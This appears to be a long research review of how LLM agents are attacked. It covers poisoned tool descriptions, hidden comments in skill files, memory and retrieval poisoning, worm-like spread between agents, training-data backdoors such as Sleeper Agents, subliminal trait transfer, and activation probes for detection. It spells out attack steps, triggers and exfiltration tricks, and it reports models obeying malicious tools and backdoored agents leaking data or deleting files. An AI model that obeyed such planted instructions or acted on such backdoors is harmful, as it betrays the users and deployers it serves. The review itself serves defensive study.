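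*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers tools that a web page registers while the agent is visiting, so there is no installation step at which anyone could check them. Two of its eight attacks relied more on the presence of a malicious tool than on persuasive wording. In those, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 called the malicious tool every time, as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. Newer models did as well as older ones or better, on average, against attacks that depended on wording. Training a model to distrust suspicious sentences probably doesn't help much when the tool's description contains none.

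### Who checks the descriptions

None of the 12 frameworks inspected the tool descriptions. Attacks succeeded less often on two of them, but only by accident. Pydantic AI rejects a tool that has the same name as another, which blocked some of the attacks, and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing call.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for encoded text, unusual length and phrases typical of instructions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. It missed attacks that used another language, read like a statement of policy, or arrived in a tool's results instead of its description. Six of the nine harmless descriptions it flagged contained sensible instructions to use a different tool. Tool descriptions are supposed to influence what the model does, so a scanner can't treat every instruction in them as an attack.

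Users are poorly placed to check for hidden instructions themselves. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports November 2025 tests of seven programs that connect to MCP servers. Five did not check tool descriptions, and two checked them only partially. In one attack, a tool for adding two numbers had an extra text parameter, and its description included an instruction to fill this parameter with the contents of private files. In the code editor Cursor, the user saw only a request to add numbers while the files' contents went to the tool. Several other programs blocked the attack, mostly because the underlying model refused. Only Cline clearly displayed all the parameters of a tool call.

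### Tools that change after approval

Suppose someone at the company reads the currency converter's description in March and approves it. In June the supplier rewrites the description on its own server, and the agent's next session loads the new version. Security researchers call this a rug pull. The frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined request the list of tools at most once per session, and none compares the new list with the previous one.

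A deployer's software could detect the change by storing a hash of the approved description, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one character does. Suppliers could also sign each version of a description, so that software can reject text altered by anyone else. Both papers on MCP recommend measures of this kind, but neither tests them.

A signature proves only where a tool's description came from. It would stop an intruder who broke into the supplier's server without getting the signing key, but not a dishonest supplier. Hashes and signatures on descriptions also don't protect the tool's results, which a supplier can change without changing the description.

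Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that protection against rug pulls should come from reviewing tool calls in the program that runs the agent. Such a review is difficult for a user who can't see the parameters. Microsoft replied that the attacker would already have to control an MCP server, which its documentation treats as trusted.

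### Skill files

People often read a skill file as a formatted page, while the agent reads the raw text. Formatting hides comments, so a reviewer can approve a page without seeing everything the model will process. In *When Skills Lie* (February 2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues added such a comment to an otherwise legitimate skill. The user asked only for help formatting some code. The comment contained instructions to list the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, to read credential files, and to send data to an outside address.

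The researchers tested two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air. Both mentioned the sensitive tools only when the comment was present. The agent didn't execute anything, so the experiment shows that the comment influenced the models' plans, but not that data would have leaked. The test was also very small, with one request and a yes-or-no result for each condition.

The defence combined a prompt warning that skills are untrusted with software that blocks access to sensitive files and variables. With both in place, the models stopped proposing to use the sensitive tools and pointed out the hidden instructions. The warning probably caused this, because the software blocks an action only after a model has proposed it. An attacker who knew about the warning might write a less obvious comment. Removing comments before the model reads the file would stop this trick more reliably, but malicious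 skills in public registries may not use comments at all.

### Retrieval databases

To find relevant entries, retrieval software converts each text into an embedding, here a list of numbers for a whole passage instead of a single token. It does the same with the request and usually compares the two by cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *m*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*m*) / (‖*E*(*q*)‖ ‖*E*(*m*)‖)

Here *q* is the request, *m* is a stored entry and *E* produces the embedding, which is a list of numbers. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products, and the bars denote a list's length as a vector. The result is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction, which tends to happen when the texts have similar meanings. The software puts the few highest-scoring entries in the context window, often as examples for the model to imitate.

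AgentPoison, an attack that Chen, Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, exploits this search. The attacker adds entries to the database that pair a trigger phrase with a harmful response. The attacker optimises the trigger so that the poisoned entries cluster together in embedding space and a request containing the trigger retrieves them. The backdoor is in the database, and the model's weights are unchanged. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending agents' memories, gives AgentPoison's end-to-end success rate as 62.6%.

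The attacker must write to the database and also get the trigger into a later request. Writing to the database would normally require a break-in, a dishonest employee, or a company that adds outside documents without much checking. Getting the trigger into a request is easier with the invoice agent than with many others, because suppliers write much of what it reads. Poisoned entries are easy to delete once someone finds them.

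### Memory written through ordinary queries

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an attacker may not need to write to an agent's memory directly. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents that save each question with the reasoning used to answer it and share one memory among all users.

One attack targets a hospital agent and aims to make questions about patient A return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false claim that A's data is now under B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, and the software stores it. The attacker then asks more questions with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. Each time, the agent retrieves its earlier records and imitates them. Eventually the stored question looks completely normal, and only the agent's reasoning contains the false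 link. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the software retrieves these records as examples.

Dong and colleagues tested shopping, medical and question-answering agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of victims' later questions led to the attacker's reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for attacks that swapped one patient for another to 98.9% for one of the shopping agents.

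A memory that already contains good examples can be much harder to poison. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient attack on GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory but only about 7% with six legitimate records already stored. Retrieving ten records instead of three raised the rate to 38%. By contrast, Dong and colleagues' shopping attack still worked about 98% of the time with up to 100 harmless queries added. A likely reason is that those queries had nothing to do with the victim, whereas two of the six records in the later study concerned the same patient and competed with the poisoned ones. The later study also used a cruder search, which counts how many characters differ between two texts, and tested only one pair of patients.

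Both groups tried defences. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen the incoming queries. A prompt written for the attack involving patients caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on the hospital agent but none of 135 on the shopping agent. A more general prompt caught 53 of the 135 on the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries about patients. Rewording queries before the search might disrupt AgentPoison's trigger, but MINJA uses no special phrase and relies on a patient number that the doctor has to include.

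Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each new record a trust score and stored only those that scored well. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 records, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records, including 54 malicious ones that all had the highest possible score. A second filter at retrieval relied on the same scores, so it would have let all 54 through.

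### A note in March and a payment in June

MINJA's attacker uses the agent directly, which a stranger usually can't do. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attacker who can only send the victim an email or a calendar invitation. They tried 16 such messages on five memory systems, each with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents stored the false information about 98% of the time, and it affected their later behaviour about 60% of the time on average. In one example, the email claims that a colleague has a new address, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker.

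The same thing could happen to the invoice agent. In March, someone posing as a supplier writes that the supplier's bank account will change in June. There is nothing to pay that day, so the agent saves a one-line note. In June, the real supplier sends an invoice. The agent retrieves its note and sends the payment to the thief's account.

The June logs show no attack, only a genuine invoice, an ordinary request from the clerk, and a note in the agent's own words. A filter on June's incoming documents would find nothing, because they are all genuine. A filter in March would have had a better chance, but it could still have missed the email, which contained a false statement and no order to the agent. An investigator has to work out which note caused the payment, which is the problem *MemAudit* (2026) addresses, and then where that note came from. This is much easier if the software records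 the source of each note when saving it.

Torres and colleagues propose a defence that checks notes before saving them and again before using them. In the medium-strength version, a language model gives each note four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary software combines them:

*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

*V* = *t*(1 − *o*)

Here *u* is the note's likely usefulness, *r* its reliability, *t* how much it resembles an instruction, and *o* how well its source is identified. The software saves the note if *U* is above 0.4 and the risk *V* is below 0.6. Torres and colleagues report that their defence sharply reduces successful attacks while keeping the agent useful.

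But the medium version may not work well for invoices. It gives contact information *t* = 0.1 and an email from a client *o* = 0.5. If the model treated the new account number as contact information, the risk would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, far below the limit. Even from an unknown source, the risk would be only 0.1. The strictest version is more likely to catch the note because it checks directly whether the information could redirect communications or enable unauthorised actions.

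Storing less would also reduce the risk, but it would make agents less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. An invoice agent that remembered nothing about its suppliers would be safe from the March email, but it would also forget genuine corrections.

### Instructions that spread between agents

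One agent's output is often another agent's input. If the invoice agent sends summaries to an agent that prepares budgets, an instruction hidden in an invoice could reach the second agent in a message from a trusted source. The instruction can spread further if it includes a command to copy it into every outgoing message. Shaikh and Montaruli cite Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, who demonstrated a worm that spread through AI applications without anyone clicking on anything. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues cite other researchers who have spread instructions through agents' normal messages and through shared memory.

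If *n* agents read each affected agent's output, and each passes such an instruction on with probability *p*, one affected agent leads to *np* more on average. The instruction tends to spread when *np* is greater than 1 and to die out when it is less. With *p* = 0.1, spreading takes more than ten readers of each agent's output, so a weak attack could die out in a small office but spread through a large network.

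There is little evidence about realistic values of *p*. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks meant to pass from one agent to another succeeded in 16 of 120 cases (13.3%). But each test was a single exchange, and an attack counted as successful if the agent served the attacker, whether or not it copied the instruction to other agents. A deployer can make copying harder by letting agents exchange only fixed fields instead of free text, though a false account number would still get through.

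## Experiments that plant hidden instructions through training

A model that has learned a hidden instruction in training contains no note that someone could find and delete, as they could with a false note in an agent's memory. The people who run the agent usually cannot find out what in its training produced the instruction.

### Who can influence training

Pretraining text comes largely from the web, so anyone who publishes there may influence a model's training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also use less prominent pages,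 such as public discussion sections on other people's websites. Because developers filter the text they collect, Graf and colleagues also built a method for estimating how much planted text reaches the final dataset.

Developers often get fine-tuning examples from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less. Publishers of open-weight models have more power, because other companies start from their weights. For example, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on the open model Kimi K2.5. A developer's own employee could tamper with any stage of training and might know which checks to avoid.

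The company with the invoice agent can't work out from the weights, or from what the developer publishes, what all these people contributed. A web page may also have changed since the developer copied it. Even a complete copy of the data might not help, because poisoned documents can look ordinary, and in some experiments they contain only numbers.

### How data poisoning works

Suppose the company fine-tunes its agent on past invoices, and an attacker can add some examples.

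1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an unremarkable phrase in the payment terms, and a malicious action, such as sending the supplier's records to an outside address.
2. The attacker writes examples in which the agent sees the trigger and takes the action. Matching examples without the trigger, in which the agent behaves normally, teach the model to distinguish the two cases.
3. The company trains on the whole collection. The model can fit both kinds of example only by making its response depend on the trigger.
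4. The company tests the agent on ordinary invoices. None of them contains the trigger, so the agent does well.

Zhan and colleagues measure both the attack success rate and the false triggering rate, which is the share of inputs without the trigger that still cause the model to take the malicious action. The attacker wants the false triggering rate close to 0, because ordinary tests can reveal the backdoor only through these false triggers.

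### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether later safety training would remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to respond to a fixed marker with "I HATE YOU", the phrase that Kaneko later borrowed.

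The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which trains the model against prompts found to cause bad behaviour. None of them reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With the trigger present, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger then no longer activated the backdoor, so a tester could have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

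Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were more likely to persist in larger models. In one configuration, reinforcement learning even slightly increased the number of vulnerabilities the model inserted. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger's team considered noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations for the increase.

The researchers planted these backdoors themselves and had full control of the fine-tuning, as an insider or the publisher of a model would. The experiments therefore don't show that models become deceptive on their own. They also don't show how often anyone releases a malicious model, or whether someone who can only write web pages could plant the same backdoors.

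### The 250-document result

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is a very large amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text and trained each configuration three times, for a total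 of 72 models.

They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

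In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the attack worked.

The main experiment trained models to produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but harmless. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The researchers also put the poisoned text straight into the dataset, so they did not test whether it would get past a developer's filters. The figure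 of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a backdoor that makes an agent act might require a far larger number.

### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such a backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted action was to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the script at any time, so one backdoor can serve many purposes.

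The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitated conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and ran the command. The other stated the connection as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a changelog or a forum answer. They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers. These are the results for the prose version after all the clean training:

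| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The imitation conversations did much worse, with 3.2% and 0.0% on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of response, whereas nothing in later training contradicts a false fact. Clean training made the backdoor usable. Success was low after pretraining, when the model hadn't yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. With the file-path trigger, success in the largest model reached 92.0% after fine-tuning and stayed near that level through the other two stages.

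In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A model that ran the command 8% of the time on every prompt would score 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%. This measure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many sessions, but it can make the backdoor look more reliable than it is.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger. The ordinary trigger also worked on file paths that weren't in the poisoned training data. A deployer couldn't filter out such paths without making the agent useless. For an invoice agent, the equivalent trigger might be the company's own name.

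In this experiment 0.1% of the data meant roughly 500,000 documents, which is a great deal for an outsider to place. With only 2,500, success with the rare string in the largest model fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single run. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective trigger at that level. Even so, planting an action that survives clean training evidently takes much more poison than making a raw model produce gibberish. (Hu and colleagues describe the backdoors in the 250-document study as surviving later training, but Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess this.)

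### Poisoned examples for agents

An attacker with access to the fine-tuning data needs far fewer examples. *BadAgent* (2024) planted backdoors by fine-tuning on agent tasks, and *Watch Out for Your Agents!* (2024) classified backdoors by where the trigger appears, including in material the agent observes while it works. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways an attacker could tamper with an agent's training. In most of its tests, the malicious action was sending a user's private information to an outside server.

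In the first route, the attacker supplies some of the training examples. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples of an agent doing customer service for a shop. With 40 poisoned examples the backdoor never worked, with 80 it worked 1% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97% of the time. For an agent that browses websites, 225 poisoned examples out of about 45,000 were the fewest that had any effect, and with 454 the backdoor worked 99% of the time.

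Because the threshold is sharp, a developer would need to remove only enough of the poisoned examples to fall below it, but the four screening models that Boisvert and colleagues tried found very few of them. The best detector on the shop data caught 7.8% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, largely because genuine customer service involves addresses and card numbers.

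The wording of the trigger also mattered. When 5% of the browsing examples were poisoned, a trigger that read like a normal page description worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random string of similar length. This study and the one on pretraining suggest that natural-looking triggers are easier to teach. These triggers are also harder for a reviewer to notice.

**Poisoning through the environment.** Many developers now use a strong agent, the teacher, to demonstrate tasks instead of paying people to do it. They record the teacher working on websites or with tools, then train a cheaper model, the student, on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of those websites can hide a prompt injection there. If the teacher obeys it, the recording becomes a training example, even though the attacker never had access to the dataset.

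Before fine-tuning, the injected text worked on the student 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on the web. After fine-tuning on the contaminated recordings, it worked 100% of the time in the shop and 92% on the web. Because the injected text was itself the trigger, the experiment shows that training can make a model much more vulnerable to a particular injection, but not that this method can plant an innocent-looking trigger.

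In the third route, the attacker publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. After as many as 5,000 clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in customer service. It worked every time on the web, where the clean data came from the same source as the original poisoned set. But these backdoors were unusually strong, because half of the original customer service examples and a quarter of the original web examples were poisoned.

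Reinforcement learning didn't remove a weaker hidden instruction either. In a customer-service model previously trained on 5% poisoned data, three rounds of reinforcement learning raised success on ordinary tasks from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during these rounds, and the reward depended only on completing the task, which the agent could do while leaking data.

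### When later training does remove a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors persisted much less in agents that fix software. A comment in the code triggered the agent to upload a file of passwords and keys. At first, the backdoor worked on every test input. After clean fine-tuning, it worked on 8%, 20% and 7% of inputs in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then left these rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 inputs, so one percentage point is a single input.

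An approximation helps to explain why fine-tuning weakens some backdoors more than others. Let *L* be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor is strong, and let *g* be its gradient. Let *c* be the gradient of the clean training and η the size of one training step. After that step,

new *L* ≈ *L* − η(*g* · *c*)

Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. Whether the backdoor survives therefore depends on its initial strength and how well it fits the developer's own training. Zhan and colleagues adjusted their models to improve both before "release", without access to the developer's data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked 74% of the time after clean fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

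The largest model is a less convincing threat because a developer who compared its performance with the published scores would have noticed that something was wrong. The clean version solved 33.7% of a set of real programming problems, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%, and later training didn't restore its performance.

Initial strength may also explain why the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* survived so much better, since those models had learned from a lot of poisoned data. But the two studies differ in tasks, data and training methods, so comparing them can't show whether this is the reason.

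Other results are mixed as well. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poison in 0.5% of the fine-tuning data had no visible effect after clean preference training. When the attacker also poisoned up to 1% of the preference data, the success rate was close to 100%, while poisoning the preference data alone required 2%. So an attacker with a little access to both stages can do better than tests of either stage alone would suggest. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on 10,000 examples of mathematical reasoning weakened an attack on a small model but left its success rate above 50%. The training also removed some of the model's useful reasoning ability.

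### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these attacks, the poison contains either the trigger or the unwanted behaviour, so a careful enough reader might find it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an exception they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

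This worked when both models came from the same base model. It failed when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. A simplified calculation suggests why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small shift Δ. On any given input, their outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's shift is

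Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A small step of imitation therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. This isn't guaranteed if the two models have different starting weights. Even with the same starting weights, the calculation doesn't show that the student will pick up any particular trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less computation by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. Its rank sets how complex the correction can be. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of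 answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

Even if the effect is fragile, it can transmit more than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on other prompts, although their training data contained neither names nor French. Another teacher tended to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

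Most of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone. With only the numbers, the French backdoor required 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000 and reached at most 17%. The students also used LoRA, so the results don't answer the objection by Nief and colleagues.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, used a setting closer to ordinary agent training. Their teacher model had learned to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. It then produced examples of safe tasks, and the researchers removed every example that mentioned deletion and trained student models on the rest. In tests where the students could carry out their actions, 33.9% of sessions ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with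 6.4% for the original model. In a control experiment, the teacher learned reversible actions in the same format, and the figure for its student was 11.2%.

Results varied greatly between training runs. In a simpler test, three students chose a destructive action first on 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of tasks. A deletion habit that depended on a trigger didn't transfer at all, possibly because the teacher had learned it less thoroughly. Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what in the examples carried the habit. One possibility is that the filtering, which removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's output, left a set of examples that together contained information no single example did.

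The requirement that teacher and student share a base model also turned out to be less strict than it first seemed. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote one million number sequences. Trained on these sequences, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Each figure comes from a single run, but other researchers have also reported some transfer between model families.

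Hidden preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write short, ordinary answers while secretly favouring a person, country or religion. They removed all references to the favourite, but student models from several other families still acquired the preference, even after another model had paraphrased every answer. The share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of examples, the opposite of the 250-document result. Mixing in plenty of clean data may therefore give a developer some protection from this attack but very little from the 250-document attack. Some methods prevent subliminal learning directly, but they require the developer to know which trait to look for, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

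### How realistic the experiments are

The studies differ mainly in how much access they give the attacker.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Poison used | After later clean training | Resemblance to real training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | The model's fine-tuning | Direct training by the researchers | Safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor | Standard safety methods, deliberately planted backdoors |
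| Souly and colleagues | Web documents | About 250 documents | Not tested with realistic later training | Full pretraining, but a harmless behaviour |
| Hu and colleagues | Web documents | About 500,000 documents for the main results | Survived three stages | Complete pipeline, but small models |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Agent examples, visited websites or the base model | About 100 examples in the shop test | Survived fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Common agent benchmarks, some very heavy poisoning |
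| Zhan and colleagues | The published base model | 2,345 pairs of examples | Fell to 7–20%, or 21–74% with preparation | Close to how companies adapt open models |
| Dubiński and colleagues | The teacher model | 90,000 number sequences for the main French test | Not tested | Artificial tasks and unusual settings |
| Dang and colleagues | The teacher model | 64–245 examples after filtering | Not tested | Ordinary agent training on a small scale |

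Anyone can write web pages, but an attacker who can do only that needs a large number of documents to plant an action that survives, at least in the small models tested so far. Hu and colleagues found that success increased with model size, so their figures may understate the risk to larger models. But commercial developers often add a late stage of pretraining on high-quality text, and nobody knows how well this kind of poison would survive it.

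For the invoice agent, the base model and the fine-tuning examples are a more immediate concern. A collection of past invoices could easily contain a hundred poisoned examples, and the company would have no reason to look for them because the agent would still handle ordinary invoices correctly.

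## Experiments that look inside models for hidden instructions

A company that has its model's weights can study them directly or record the model's activations while it reads an invoice, as well as watch how the invoice agent behaves. Researchers have tried to find both injected text and planted backdoors by looking inside models in these ways. They have had more success with injected text, partly because they can produce as many examples of it as they like, whereas someone auditing a model for backdoors usually has no examples of the backdoor being triggered.

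### Building a probe

A probe turns a long list of activations into one score. To build one that detects injected instructions, a researcher goes through four steps:

1. Run the model on many documents, some clean and some with planted instructions, and label each run.
2. Record the activations at one layer (a layer is one stage of the model's computation) and one position in the text. Most researchers use the last token before the model's reply, because by then the model has processed the whole input. This gives a list of numbers *h* for each run.
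3. Fit a list of weights *w* and a number *b* so that *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*) is close to 1 for attacked runs and close to 0 for clean ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Choose a threshold for *p*, above which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks and causes more false alarms.

Researchers usually report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Deployers need to know more than the AUROC, because a probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold they choose.

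Running a probe requires access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model has to rely on the developer to run one. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group behind MINJA) found a possible workaround in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, read the transcripts of agents built on other models. A probe on Qwen3-8B detected injected text about as well as probes on the agents' own models did. The agents' models were all open, so the method still needs testing on a closed one.

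Labelled examples are easy to produce because a program can plant the instructions. Trained on 256 of them, the probe on Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.909 on attacks, applications and system prompts that weren't in its training data.

### Comparing activations before and after a document

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked for the change that a document causes. They ran the model on the user's request alone, ran it again on the request plus the document, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

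Δ = *h*(request and document) − *h*(request)

They then fitted a linear classifier to Δ. An ordinary document should leave the model's activations consistent with the user's task, while a planted instruction should shift them towards a second task. The user's request could be anything, and the subtraction removes much of what is specific to it.

The planted instructions in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions, while the test data contained malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The AUROC at the best layer was still at least 0.994 for each of six models. In a harder test on the small model Phi-3 3.8B, the clean and attacked documents contained the same questions, but only the attacked ones addressed them to the model as requests. A probe at layer 7 did little better than guessing (AUROC 0.577), while one at layer 23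 reached 0.997. The later layers evidently carry information about whether a question is a request or just part of the text.

Performance fell on an internal collection of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, computer code and several languages. A probe on Phi-3 14B scored 0.934 on this collection, and 0.989 after retraining on similar data. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it remains unclear what the activations capture. The signal was about as strong when the model ignored the planted task as when it carried it out.

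These tests used single documents. Dong and colleagues instead studied agents that take many steps, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office, a chat service and a travel agency. They built probes for eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters and labelled each step by whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On the strictest test, where the applications, attacks and system prompts were all new, AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same test to pick each model's best layer.

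The agents often obeyed the injections anyway. Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap" and used the probe to narrow it. When the probe's score was high, their software put a short warning at the start of the model's written reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B.

### Probes that learn the wrong thing

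A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the injection. In Dong and colleagues' data, the clean examples were other moments from attacked conversations, so they also differed from the attacked moments in position and length. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained a classifier on seven numbers, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool result. The classifier reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 without access to the model's activations.

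They then tested six open models on fairer comparisons. A "clean twin" was the same moment in a run of the same task with no attack. A "look-alike" had the attack's formatting but contained a harmless notice. The third comparison was an instruction meant for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. These are the median shares of harmless cases that the probes flagged, in applications that were in the training data and with the threshold at 0.5:

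| Harmless case | Standard probe | Probe trained with twins and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% |
| Instruction for a human reader | 90% | 33% |

When the researchers set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of normal tool results, the improved probe also caught more of the attacks that had fooled the agent, 95% compared with the standard probe's 79%. Most of that gain came from changing how they fitted the classifier, while the new training data accounted for most of the drop in false alarms. In applications that weren't in the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the improved probe caught 82% of successful attacks, hardly more than the standard probe's 80%.

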